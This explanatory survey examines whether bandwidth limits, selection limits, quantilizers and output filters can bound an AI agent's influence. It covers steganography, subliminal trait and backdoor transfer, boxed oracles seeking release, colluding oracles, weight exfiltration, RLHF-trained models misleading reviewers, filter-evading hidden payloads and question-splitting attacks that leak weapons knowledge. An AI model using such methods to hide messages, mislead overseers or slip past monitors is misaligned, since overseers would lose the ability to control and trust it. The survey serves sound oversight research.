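Anwar and colleagues define hidden content by its usefulness, which avoids the need for a model of innocent messages. They compare a receiver, who may know how to decode a text, with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. For each reader, the usable information I is the best average score they can reach on a chosen task with the text, minus the best they can reach without it. The steganographic gap is

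Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

A positive gap means the text contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel cannot. Dividing the gap by I(receiver) gives the share of the receiver's usable information that the sentinel does not get.

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel must each guess which of four vaults holds a document, and both start with a 25% chance of being right. After reading the laser's coordinates, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel is still right 25% of the time. The gap is 70 percentage points and the share is 1. If the sentinel were instead right 60% of the time, the gap would be 35 points and the share 0.5.

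Anwar and colleagues deliberately created their test cases because they judged in April 2026 that language models had only a nascent ability to hide messages. In one test, they trained models to use private codewords while keeping track of coin flips. A model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 points and that of a sentinel model that knew only some of the codewords by 37 points. The share of the gain that the sentinel missed was therefore 0.29. It was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned no codewords.

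In another test, a model wrote summaries of loan applications with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without naming their nationality. The summaries helped an ordinary model predict the loan decisions as much as they helped the model that wrote them, so there was no positive gap. The definition therefore leaves out this kind of slant and counts it as public, even if a person reading one summary would not notice it.

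The method works only if the overseer can show the text to both readers, safely test what they do with it, and see the effect during the test. A payload meant for an AI system that does not exist yet would have no visible effect during the test. The overseer also has to choose the right task. In one experiment, the same partly scrambled texts gave a gap near zero when the task was to solve a maths problem, but a large gap when it was to spot remarks about being evaluated. The choice of sentinel matters too, because a weaker model sometimes gained more from a text than the receiver did, which made the gap negative.

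### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. Then they train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on those answers without showing it the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

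The task leaves a lot of room for hidden information. A typical prompt asks for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits each. Ten freely chosen numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 such answers can carry about a million bits. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and training on them changes the student, even though nobody asks the teacher to hide anything.

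The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small adapter, a set of added weights that leaves the original model untouched, the student named the cat 87% of the time. Penalties that kept the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect.

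Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of adapters such as LoRA, and weak when the adapter was too small or too large. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and found that the effect fell steadily as adapters grew. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without any adapter in a small model, Pythia-160M.

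Another result from Nief and colleagues shows that a test under the wrong instruction could easily miss a student's preference. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The figure fell to 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with one that called the student Qwen, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The type of question also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

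Researchers disagree about how similar the student must be to the teacher for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both must start from the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in tests with three animals. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They measured transfer by counting the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did.

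| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

These results come from small models and many training settings, so the percentages do not predict how often transfer would happen in practice. The results do show that transfer can happen without shared initial weights. Some pairs showed large effects that the medians do not reflect. In one pair with different initial weights and data order, the preference rose by 61.1 points.

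Part of the signal can be simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, removing any link to the prompt or to the preceding numbers. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. An overseer could therefore examine every list and find nothing odd, because some of the preference shows up only in the frequencies across thousands of lists.

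*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the effect extends beyond favourite animals to learned abilities and to backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular cue sets off. In a letter-counting task, the best student's accuracy rose from 27.3% before training to 59.8% after. But students did not reach their teachers' level, and in one of the harder tasks, transfer required the teacher's full probabilities rather than just its answers.

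Prose can carry preferences too. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes answers that hint at its preference. Students still pick up the preference, even across model families, although Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often find subtle traces of it in the text. In another variant, researchers use the teacher only to select examples from an existing dataset, and the selection passes on the preference. An agent whose exempted output is just a list of documents to keep could therefore influence a model that developers later train on those documents.

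A training process can learn almost nothing from one pair of laser coordinates, but it can learn much more from the thousands of reports a council assistant writes. If developers use those reports to train the assistant's successor from the same base model, the successor could inherit the assistant's traits. The conditioned penalty would not count those traits, because they follow from the reports. This could happen even if the assistant gains nothing from hiding a message.

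## Whether limiting the size of the output bounds its influence

One way to limit persuasion, instructions and hidden payloads together is to make the output smaller. A bandwidth limit of n bits lets an agent choose between at most 2^n outputs, so an agent with one bit can only answer yes or no, and an agent with 10 bits can pick one of 1,024 answers. This cap is mathematically guaranteed, but it doubles with each added bit, so it soon becomes too large to restrict the agent much.

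### What n bits guarantee

Suppose the agent can send any of 2^n messages, and let h(m) be the probability that some harm follows if people receive message m. If a random system chose the message, with every message equally likely, the probability of harm would be the average of all the h(m). Call this average ε. The h(m) then add up to 2^n × ε, and since none of them is negative, no single one can be larger than that sum. So even if the agent deliberately sends the most harmful message,

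h(m) ≤ 2^n × ε.

If the message is 10 bits long and ε is one in a million, the worst message causes the harm with probability at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand.

The bound can be reached, for example when a thief has one attempt at a six-digit code. A blind guess works one time in a million. An agent that knows the code can use 10 bits to tell the thief which of 1,024 groups of codes contains it. That leaves about 977 possible codes, so a guess works about one time in a thousand. With 20 bits, the agent could send the whole code.

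The table applies the bound to several outputs, again with an ε of one in a million.

| Output | Bits | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 in a million |
| One of 1,024 answers | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Any four letters | 18.8 | 46% |
| The laser's two four-digit coordinates | 26.6 | No limit (the formula gives 100) |
| A 1,000-character letter | 4,755 | No limit (the formula gives about 10^1425) |

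A probability can't be more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule anything out in the last two rows. For the letter, the bound would help only if ε were below about 1 in 10^1431, which nobody could check by experiment. Even showing with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million would take about three million trials without any harm. For a short list of answers, people can instead think about each answer separately.

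The bound also assumes that people react to a message the same way whether the agent or the random system chose it. If the town council knows that a message is random, the council will ignore it, and ε will be close to 0. The agent's messages would then look harmless under the formula too, although the council acts on those. So ε has to describe random messages that people trust as much as the agent's. The value of ε can also go out of date if the council comes to rely on the agent more, as in Oberman's model.

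### Few choices, high stakes

Limiting the number of bits in an agent's output limits how many answers it can choose between, but each answer can still have large consequences. Suppose a government asks an agent whether to keep its currency or join a currency union. One of the two policies would cause a deep recession, and the agent knows which. A random answer would pick the bad policy half the time, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves the agent able to cause the recession with a single bit.

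The agent doesn't have to explain how to introduce a currency or persuade anyone that it's a good idea. Civil servants have already written thousands of pages of plans for both policies, and the bit determines which plans they carry out.

A bandwidth limit therefore works best when almost all permitted answers are harmless and the danger would come from something elaborate, such as a manipulative letter the agent would have to write itself. It works badly when ordinary answers often do harm. If one bridge design in 50 on a list is unsafe, even a 6-bit limit is useless, because it lets the agent choose among 64 designs.

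### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design based on a limit on output size, called a low-bandwidth oracle. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward for escaping from its box, and that at least one possible output would get people to release it. The designers give it a list of permitted answers that leaves out any such output. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

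For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That length depends on the situation. Twenty bits are enough for a six-digit code, and one bit is enough for the currency decision.

The list also tells the oracle part of what people want to know. If it names the companies on a stock exchange, the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward could then be

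(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 1,000 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, about 0.90 for the 100th and 0 for the worst.

The oracle must optimize only the reward for its current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead people to release it.

People still read and act on the answer, so it can change the outcome it predicts. If investors hear that a company's shares will rise, they may buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. "Which bank will fail first?" would be a bad question, because the answer could start a run on a healthy bank.

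An oracle that can only choose from a short list can still help with difficult judgments. People could ask it which of several research projects to fund, then fund both its choice and a randomly chosen project. They would reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, which they could judge subjectively.

*Oracle paper*, a post about later work on these designs, describes the problem as a kind of cryptography. Alice wants accurate answers from her oracle without letting it pass key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. A bandwidth limit restricts what Alice can learn as much as what Eve can.

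### Combining several short answers

Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this may be dangerous, because two messages that are each safe alone can be harmful when combined.

For example, two oracles might each choose from a list of 32 cleaning products. Someone could check all 64 entries and find nothing worse than bleach on one list and ammonia on the other. But there are 1,024 possible pairs, and a cleaner who mixes bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas.

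The oracles have a reason to cooperate if nobody can judge the first answer until the second arrives. If the two halves form a message that gets them released, both receive the maximum reward. If people can check the first answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second, the first oracle gains nothing from what comes later. The best questions therefore break down into small parts that people can check one at a time. The laser's coordinates can't be checked this way, since firing with only one of them would miss the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein's two-agent version avoids the problem by having each agent plan as if the other coordinate won't arrive.

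The bound depends on the total number of bits across all answers. Two 5-bit answers allow 2^10 combinations, and one yes-or-no answer a day for a year allows 2^365. Rewarding the oracle for each answer separately removes its motive to combine them but doesn't reduce the number of combinations. The safety of a long series of answers therefore depends on whether the oracle has the short-sighted goal its designers intended.

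### Refusals and timing

An agent can also convey information by declining to answer. With "yes", "no" and a refusal, it has three choices, or about 1.6 bits. If it can also choose which of 60 seconds to respond in, it has 180 choices, or about 7.5 bits. Operators can remove the timing signal by releasing every response after the same delay. Refusals are harder to remove because even an honest agent sometimes doesn't know the answer. Over 1,000 questions, the pattern of refusals could carry up to 1,000 bits, even if every answer the agent gave was correct.

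*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) counts this extra option. It describes a program that sits between a language model and its tools. The program passes on a requested action if the action's type is in a declared set D, and otherwise returns a denial. Each request therefore has at most |D| + 1 outcomes, which carry at most log2(|D| + 1) bits. With ten permitted types of action, that is about 3.5 bits. A series of eight requests has 11^8, or about 214 million, possible sequences of outcomes, few enough for a program to check them all.

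Checking whole sequences is sensible because some answers are dangerous only together. However, Metere's program checks sequences against the agent's permissions and does not predict what people will do afterwards. The 3.5 bits also cover only the type of action. If one permitted type is sending an email, the text of the email can carry thousands more bits.

### Why a slow channel can still be dangerous

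Computer security researchers have traditionally judged covert channels by their capacity, the highest long-run rate at which they can carry information. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that capacity alone can be a very poor measure of the risk.

They describe a channel that carries one bit at a time and takes twice as long for each new bit. The first bit takes 1 tick of a clock, and the next three take 2, 4 and 8. After n bits, 2^n − 1 ticks have passed, so the average rate is

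n / (2^n − 1).

This rate falls towards 0 as n grows, so the channel has zero capacity, but it still delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang propose adding a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message the operators will tolerate, how quickly it can get through and how accurately it arrives. The operators might accept ten bits in a week but not in a second. An exempted output needs a similar standard. If the laser agent answers one question and then shuts down forever, its long-run rate is 0, but the extra digits of its answer could still trigger a flaw in the control program.

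Adding noise to a channel reduces how much a spy can send through it, but it also makes the system less useful to everyone else. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database that makes a change only if every user approves it. A spy can signal to an accomplice by approving or rejecting the accomplice's changes, which carries one bit per attempt if nobody else rejects them. Suppose there are 15 users and the system makes each of them reject 10% of changes at random. The spy's channel then has a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, but even without spies, a change needs nearly five attempts on average. At 30%, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits per attempt, and a change needs about 211 attempts on average.

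Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy*, distinguish systems that fail as soon as a small, fixed amount of information gets out from systems that fail only if information flows out fast enough. They argue that capacity is a particularly poor measure for the first kind. A vault that opens with a code is an example of the first kind.

### Where rate limits do work

Rate limits are much better at preventing the theft of very large files. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can take up about a terabyte. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that most secrets, such as emails or source code, are much smaller. If the servers can send out only 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who completely controls them still needs about ten days to steal a terabyte.

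The limit can't be lower than the amount of data customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model, so a limit alone would delay a thief by only about a day. Compressing the text before sending it would allow a lower limit.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) lists limits on outgoing traffic among the company's protections for model weights. Security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time to a point where undetected theft would be very difficult. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that the wider set of safeguards proved feasible and that the company has since worked to improve them.

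These limits do almost nothing to stop persuasive text or short secrets. A limit that made a terabyte take a year to steal would still let out 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly a million pages of text. The research organization RAND similarly says that the ideas behind AI models, unlike the weights, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

### Limiting selection instead of length

An output can be long even though the agent has had little influence over it. If someone picks a 60-page bridge design at random from the work of ordinary engineers, the design contains a lot of information, but none of it comes from the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* measures how strongly a process selects its results. If a random choice would do at least as well with probability p, the process has exerted log2(1/p) bits of selection. A design that only one in 1,024 ordinary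 designs could match therefore represents 10 bits, however many pages it has.

A limit on selection gives a more general version of the 2^n bound. Let P(m) be the probability that an ordinary source produces message m, and Q(m) the probability that the agent sends it. If Q(m) is never more than k times P(m), then

Σ Q(m)h(m) ≤ k × Σ P(m)h(m).

The agent is then at most k times as likely to cause harm as the ordinary source. A bandwidth limit is the special case where the ordinary source picks at random from all 2^n messages and k is 2^n.

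The council could apply this by collecting 1,024 designs from ordinary engineers and asking the agent for the number of the best one. The council then gets a full 60-page design even though the agent sends only 10 bits. If one ordinary design in a million is catastrophic, the chance that any of the 1,024 is catastrophic is about one in a thousand, so even an agent trying to pick a catastrophic design would have at most that chance of succeeding. The agent also can't add a strange weld that no engineer drew. But someone has to produce 1,024 designs, and the agent can't propose anything the engineers didn't think of.

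### Taking a rare success as given

Armstrong and Levinstein's stock-picking agent, which they call a "probability pump", also limits selection, but does so without a list of complete designs. Its penalty is calculated given A, the announcement of success, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true when the agent is off.

Let H be any harm. In the world without the agent, the probability of H once A has happened is

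P(H|¬X,A) = P(H and A|¬X) / P(A|¬X).

H and A together can't be more likely than H alone, so this is at most P(H|¬X) divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000 times the ordinary probability of the harm. If the remaining penalty is near zero, the world with the agent looks almost the same as the world without it once A has happened, so nearly the same limit applies. A harm with an ordinary probability of one in a million rises to at most about one in a thousand. If the ordinary probability is 1%, the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

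The penalty has to be very close to zero for the guarantee to be useful. If the penalty is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two worlds, and the agent reduces it to 0.01, the probability of the harm could still be 0.001 + 0.01, or 11 times the intended limit. If the penalty is instead the largest single difference, even a tiny value gives little assurance, because adding unrelated variables makes it smaller, as the weather did in the bridge example. The guarantee also covers only harms that the chosen variables record and the agent foresees. It applies only when A happens, so if the stock does badly, this penalty doesn't limit what else the agent may have done.

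Armstrong and Levinstein stress that people should not simply tell the agent to bring about the announcement, because it might then get someone to make the announcement falsely. In a world without the agent, the announcement is a reasonable sign of success, and the penalty is supposed to keep the world with the agent close to the world without it.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit selection is to have the agent choose partly at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed agents that do this, called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions from a base distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best few percent. The base distribution could, for instance, weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

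Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely bridge designs and 10 of them have the dangerous weld. A design picked at random has a 0.1% chance of having it. Because the weld saves money, all 10 are among the cheapest 100. A quantilizer that picks at random from the cheapest 1% then has a 10% chance of choosing the weld, which is 100 times the original chance. This is the maximum increase, since no design becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. An agent that always picks the cheapest design might choose the weld every time.

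The same reasoning applies to expected harm. Picking from the top 10% makes it at most 10 times what it would be under the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm this low.

MIRI says quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a harm depends on two choices together, as with the bleach and the ammonia, two factors of 100 can multiply to 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and shows that a computer can find the right strategy efficiently, but it assumes that costs are independent. That assumption is hard to justify for harms that come from combining answers.

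### Objections to limits on selection

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Selecting from a smaller top fraction seems to improve performance, so operators may keep shrinking the fraction until the system suddenly fails. In the bridge example, they would see cheaper and cheaper designs that all pass the load test, while the chance of getting the weld rose from 0.1% to 10%.

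*Embedded Agency* also argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that are also quantilizers. Taylor's answer is that handing a task to an unrestricted optimizer would be a bizarre action under a sensible base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. If one ordinary person in a million would do so, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do it at most one time in 10,000. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people now routinely give tasks to powerful AI agents, and a base distribution that copies what people do would contain many such actions.

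Copying people is difficult because a system has to learn the base distribution from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that must stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted person. Training can ensure that the imitation gives a reasonable probability to what the person does, but not that it gives a low enough probability to everything the person would never do. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitation while behaving very differently from the person. Preventing this requires a fairly tight limit on how far the agent can depart from the imitation, and more training data allows that limit to be relaxed only extremely slowly.

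Developers often limit how far a trained model departs, on average, from its base model. They express this limit in relative entropy, which Cachin used to measure how well a hidden message blends in. It is weaker than a quantilizer's limit, which caps how much more likely any single output can become. Suppose a base model sends a certain message one time in a billion and the trained model sends it one time in a thousand. The message is a million times as likely, but the relative entropy is only about 0.02 bits.

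*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows how training can exploit this gap. If the scoring system wrongly gives that rare message a score of a million, sending it one time in a thousand raises the average score by 1,000. The model then scores very well with almost no measured departure from the base model and no real improvement in its answers. There are many other ways to get a high score, and whether a model learns this one depends on how training goes. Capping each message's score would prevent the problem. With a cap of 1, the same trick would add at most 0.001 to the average.

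*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a method that needs no model of human behaviour. People choose a random subset of all possible outputs and accept an answer only if it is good enough and belongs to the subset. The one-page summary of the bridge report had about 3 × 10^23 acceptable versions. Suppose 10^12 of them are dangerous, and the subset contains one in every 10^18 possible outputs. The chance that the subset includes any dangerous version is at most one in a million, but it still includes about 300,000 acceptable ones.

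The size of the subset is hard to choose without knowing how many versions are dangerous. If the agent gives no answer, people may assume the subset was too small and try a larger one. An agent trying to send a dangerous version could keep refusing to answer until the subset was large enough to include one. Comparing answers from several different agents might reveal this, unless they all refused for the same reason.

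The method also assumes that dangerous outputs are rare among acceptable ones. This is plausible for messages that trigger an obscure software flaw, but not for slanted summaries. If one acceptable version in ten favours the bridge, about 30,000 of the 300,000 versions in the subset will favour it, and the agent can send any of them.

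## Whether filtering the output bounds its influence

Reducing the number of possible summaries does little to prevent slant, because the reduction doesn't depend on what each summary says. An output filter is a person or program that inspects each output before anyone acts on it. A blocking filter passes or stops the output, and a rewriting filter changes it before passing it on. A formal checker passes an output only if it meets a specification exact enough for a computer to test, such as being a valid proof of a given theorem.

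What a filter has to recognize depends on how the output could do harm.

| Route | A blocking filter must recognize | A rewriting filter must remove | A formal specification must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | That a true and readable page plays down something important | The slant, which requires knowing what a balanced page would contain | What counts as balance |
| Instructions | That following the plan will cause harm, perhaps years later | The harmful step, without spoiling the plan | Every way in which the result must not fail |
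| Hidden payload | A pattern that looks like an ordinary choice of words or digits | Every free choice, whether or not it carries anything | The one permitted form of each answer |

### Where blocking works

Blocking is most reliable when the operators know exactly which text must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared defences against attackers who try to talk a language model into revealing secrets. Every defence eventually failed except a program that searched each response for the secrets, which let none through in 15,000 attacks. The search worked because attackers couldn't fool it as they could the model, and because the operators had a complete list of the secrets. No such list exists for misleading summaries or unsafe bridge designs. A search for exact text would also miss a password that the agent spelled out in the first letters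 of its sentences.

Without a list, the filter has to judge each output. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters on a range of language models, using prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Giving the filters more computing power lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but it levelled off above zero.

A filter's average success rate can also understate the danger from an agent that has a reason to get past it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful bridge designs. If the agent can write 100 of them and predict which ones the filter will stop, it will find about five that would pass and can submit one of those.

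### What reviewers miss

Human reviewers often miss errors even when the agent makes no effort to hide them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed just 28 of these 71 defects, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail.

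The bridge with the bad weld has a silent defect of this kind, since it passes its load test. Time and skill seem to help people fix such defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

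Omissions are especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The tests used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The council could also give its reviewer the consultant's full report, which would make the missing findings easier to spot. But Litvak cites an earlier test in which models were bad at finding deleted passages even when they had the original document.

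Training can make review harder still. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people rate highly. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, reviewers approved more of the model's outputs, although the outputs were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 percentage points on the programming task. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

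Later work disputes how far this result applies to normal training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the ratings during training was never given the stories. The critics fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer base model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues had replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers don't have time to read everything.

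The critics did not repeat the experiments with human reviewers, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. It is better evidence that hurried reviewers accept more wrong answers once a model has learned to make them look right, however it learned to do so. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research will probably contain errors that look right, because training on human feedback removes only the errors that the judges notice.

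### The output-filter theorem

Better reviewers would catch more of these errors, but some harmful outputs could escape any practical filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their filter sees the prompt and the answer. It may use more computing power than the language model, but not enough to break the cryptography. A function H gives how harmful each answer would be if released into the world. The filter may have learned from examples of harmful answers, but it cannot look up the value of H for a new answer.

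The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of time to solve however many computers work on it. One such puzzle, from 1996, starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. Each step needs the previous result, so the steps can't be divided among computers.

In a toy version, n is 77, the starting number is 2 and t is 10. The successive results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle-maker can take a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 6 × 10 leaves a remainder of 4, so the puzzle-maker can replace 1,024 with 4 and calculate 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone else to factor and t can be enormous.

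The proof starts from an ordinary model M and constructs a malicious model M′ in three steps.

1. M writes by chance. At each point it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and random bits decide which word it uses.
2. M′ uses the same probabilities but replaces the random bits with a string it has prepared. The string contains a time-lock puzzle and a harmful message encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the string looks random, so the text looks just like text from M.
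3. A new harm function, H′, works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and rates the text by how harmful the message is.

The outputs of M′ are harmful under H′, but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. Such a filter could stop them only by stopping harmless outputs just as often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a different framework, where harm is binary instead of numerical.

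The theorem shows only that such outputs exist, so typical harmful outputs may still be detectable. Ball and colleagues construct both the malicious model and the harm function to prove it. On outputs from the ordinary model, H′ almost always gives the same rating as the original H. A bomb recipe is as harmful and as easy to recognize as before, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a filter to miss it.

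The construction also needs an output with enough random choices to hold the puzzle and the message. A page of prose might have enough, but two four-digit laser coordinates do not. As with any hidden payload, something in the world must also unpack the message and act on it. Ball and colleagues make the puzzle too hard for any real computer to solve, which the proof allows because H′ stands for nature and need not be a program. A real machine could unpack the message if the puzzle were easier, but then the guarantee would cover only filters that run for much less time than the machine.

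Ball and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. This example is realistic, but it is hard to judge because its effects are hard to predict. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it contains no puzzle, and a careful reviewer might well notice the exclusion.

They defend their artificial construction by noting that weaknesses that once looked contrived have led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. For an exempted output, a narrower conclusion is enough. If an agent can write free prose and may be malicious, no efficient filter that only reads the prose can guarantee that nothing harmful gets through, even if the filter catches every harmful output in every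 test.

### Comparing several models

A filter may do better if it has more than the output to work with. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of three pictures of a horse in a meadow, each made by a different model. One picture encodes a credit card number, and nobody can tell which by looking. But the model that made that picture gives it a much higher probability than the other two models do, because the picture was selected to fit the number.

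The method draws an output from one of several models at random and computes the probability that each model would have produced it. Suppose there are three models and the operators trust that at least two are safe, without knowing which. The method accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If all three are equal, it always accepts. If two models give the output a probability of one in a billion and the third gives it one in a thousand, it accepts about three times in a million. After a rejection it draws again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

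The risk of a harmful output is then at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, and an answer can leak at most log2(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or 2 bits when R = 3. Like the limits described earlier, this one restricts selection, with the other models serving as the ordinary source.

The method is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same output. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If one model gives each of 100 words half the probability that another does, their probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of about 10^30, and the method will almost never accept an output. It also can't help if all the models make the same mistake. Leakage adds up over repeated questions.

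### Harmful conclusions from harmless answers

A filter that judges each answer separately can also miss harm that comes from combining several answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about biology and chemistry whose answers could help someone make weapons. A small language model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the answers. The paper compares this method with a jailbreak, in which the small model tries to get the larger one to answer the forbidden question directly.

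They measured success by how much more confident the small model became in the correct answer. If its confidence was a before the attack and b afterwards, the leakage is

b log(b/a).

With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 25% to 90% is a leakage of 1.66 bits. Multiplying by b keeps the figure small if the attacker still doubts the answer. Rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 0.03 bits and the second as 2.85 bits.

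On the biology questions, splitting the question leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak with both small models. It also triggered the filters less often. One of the models triggered them 0.34 times per attack when it split the question and 1.15 times when it used the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was statistically clear with only one of the two models.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on how leakage adds up. If the expected leakage from any single answer is at most ε, the expected leakage from k answers is at most

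kε + D.

D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the truth is known. If the answering model always gives the same true reply to each question, D is 0, and 20 answers leak at most 20 times as much as one.

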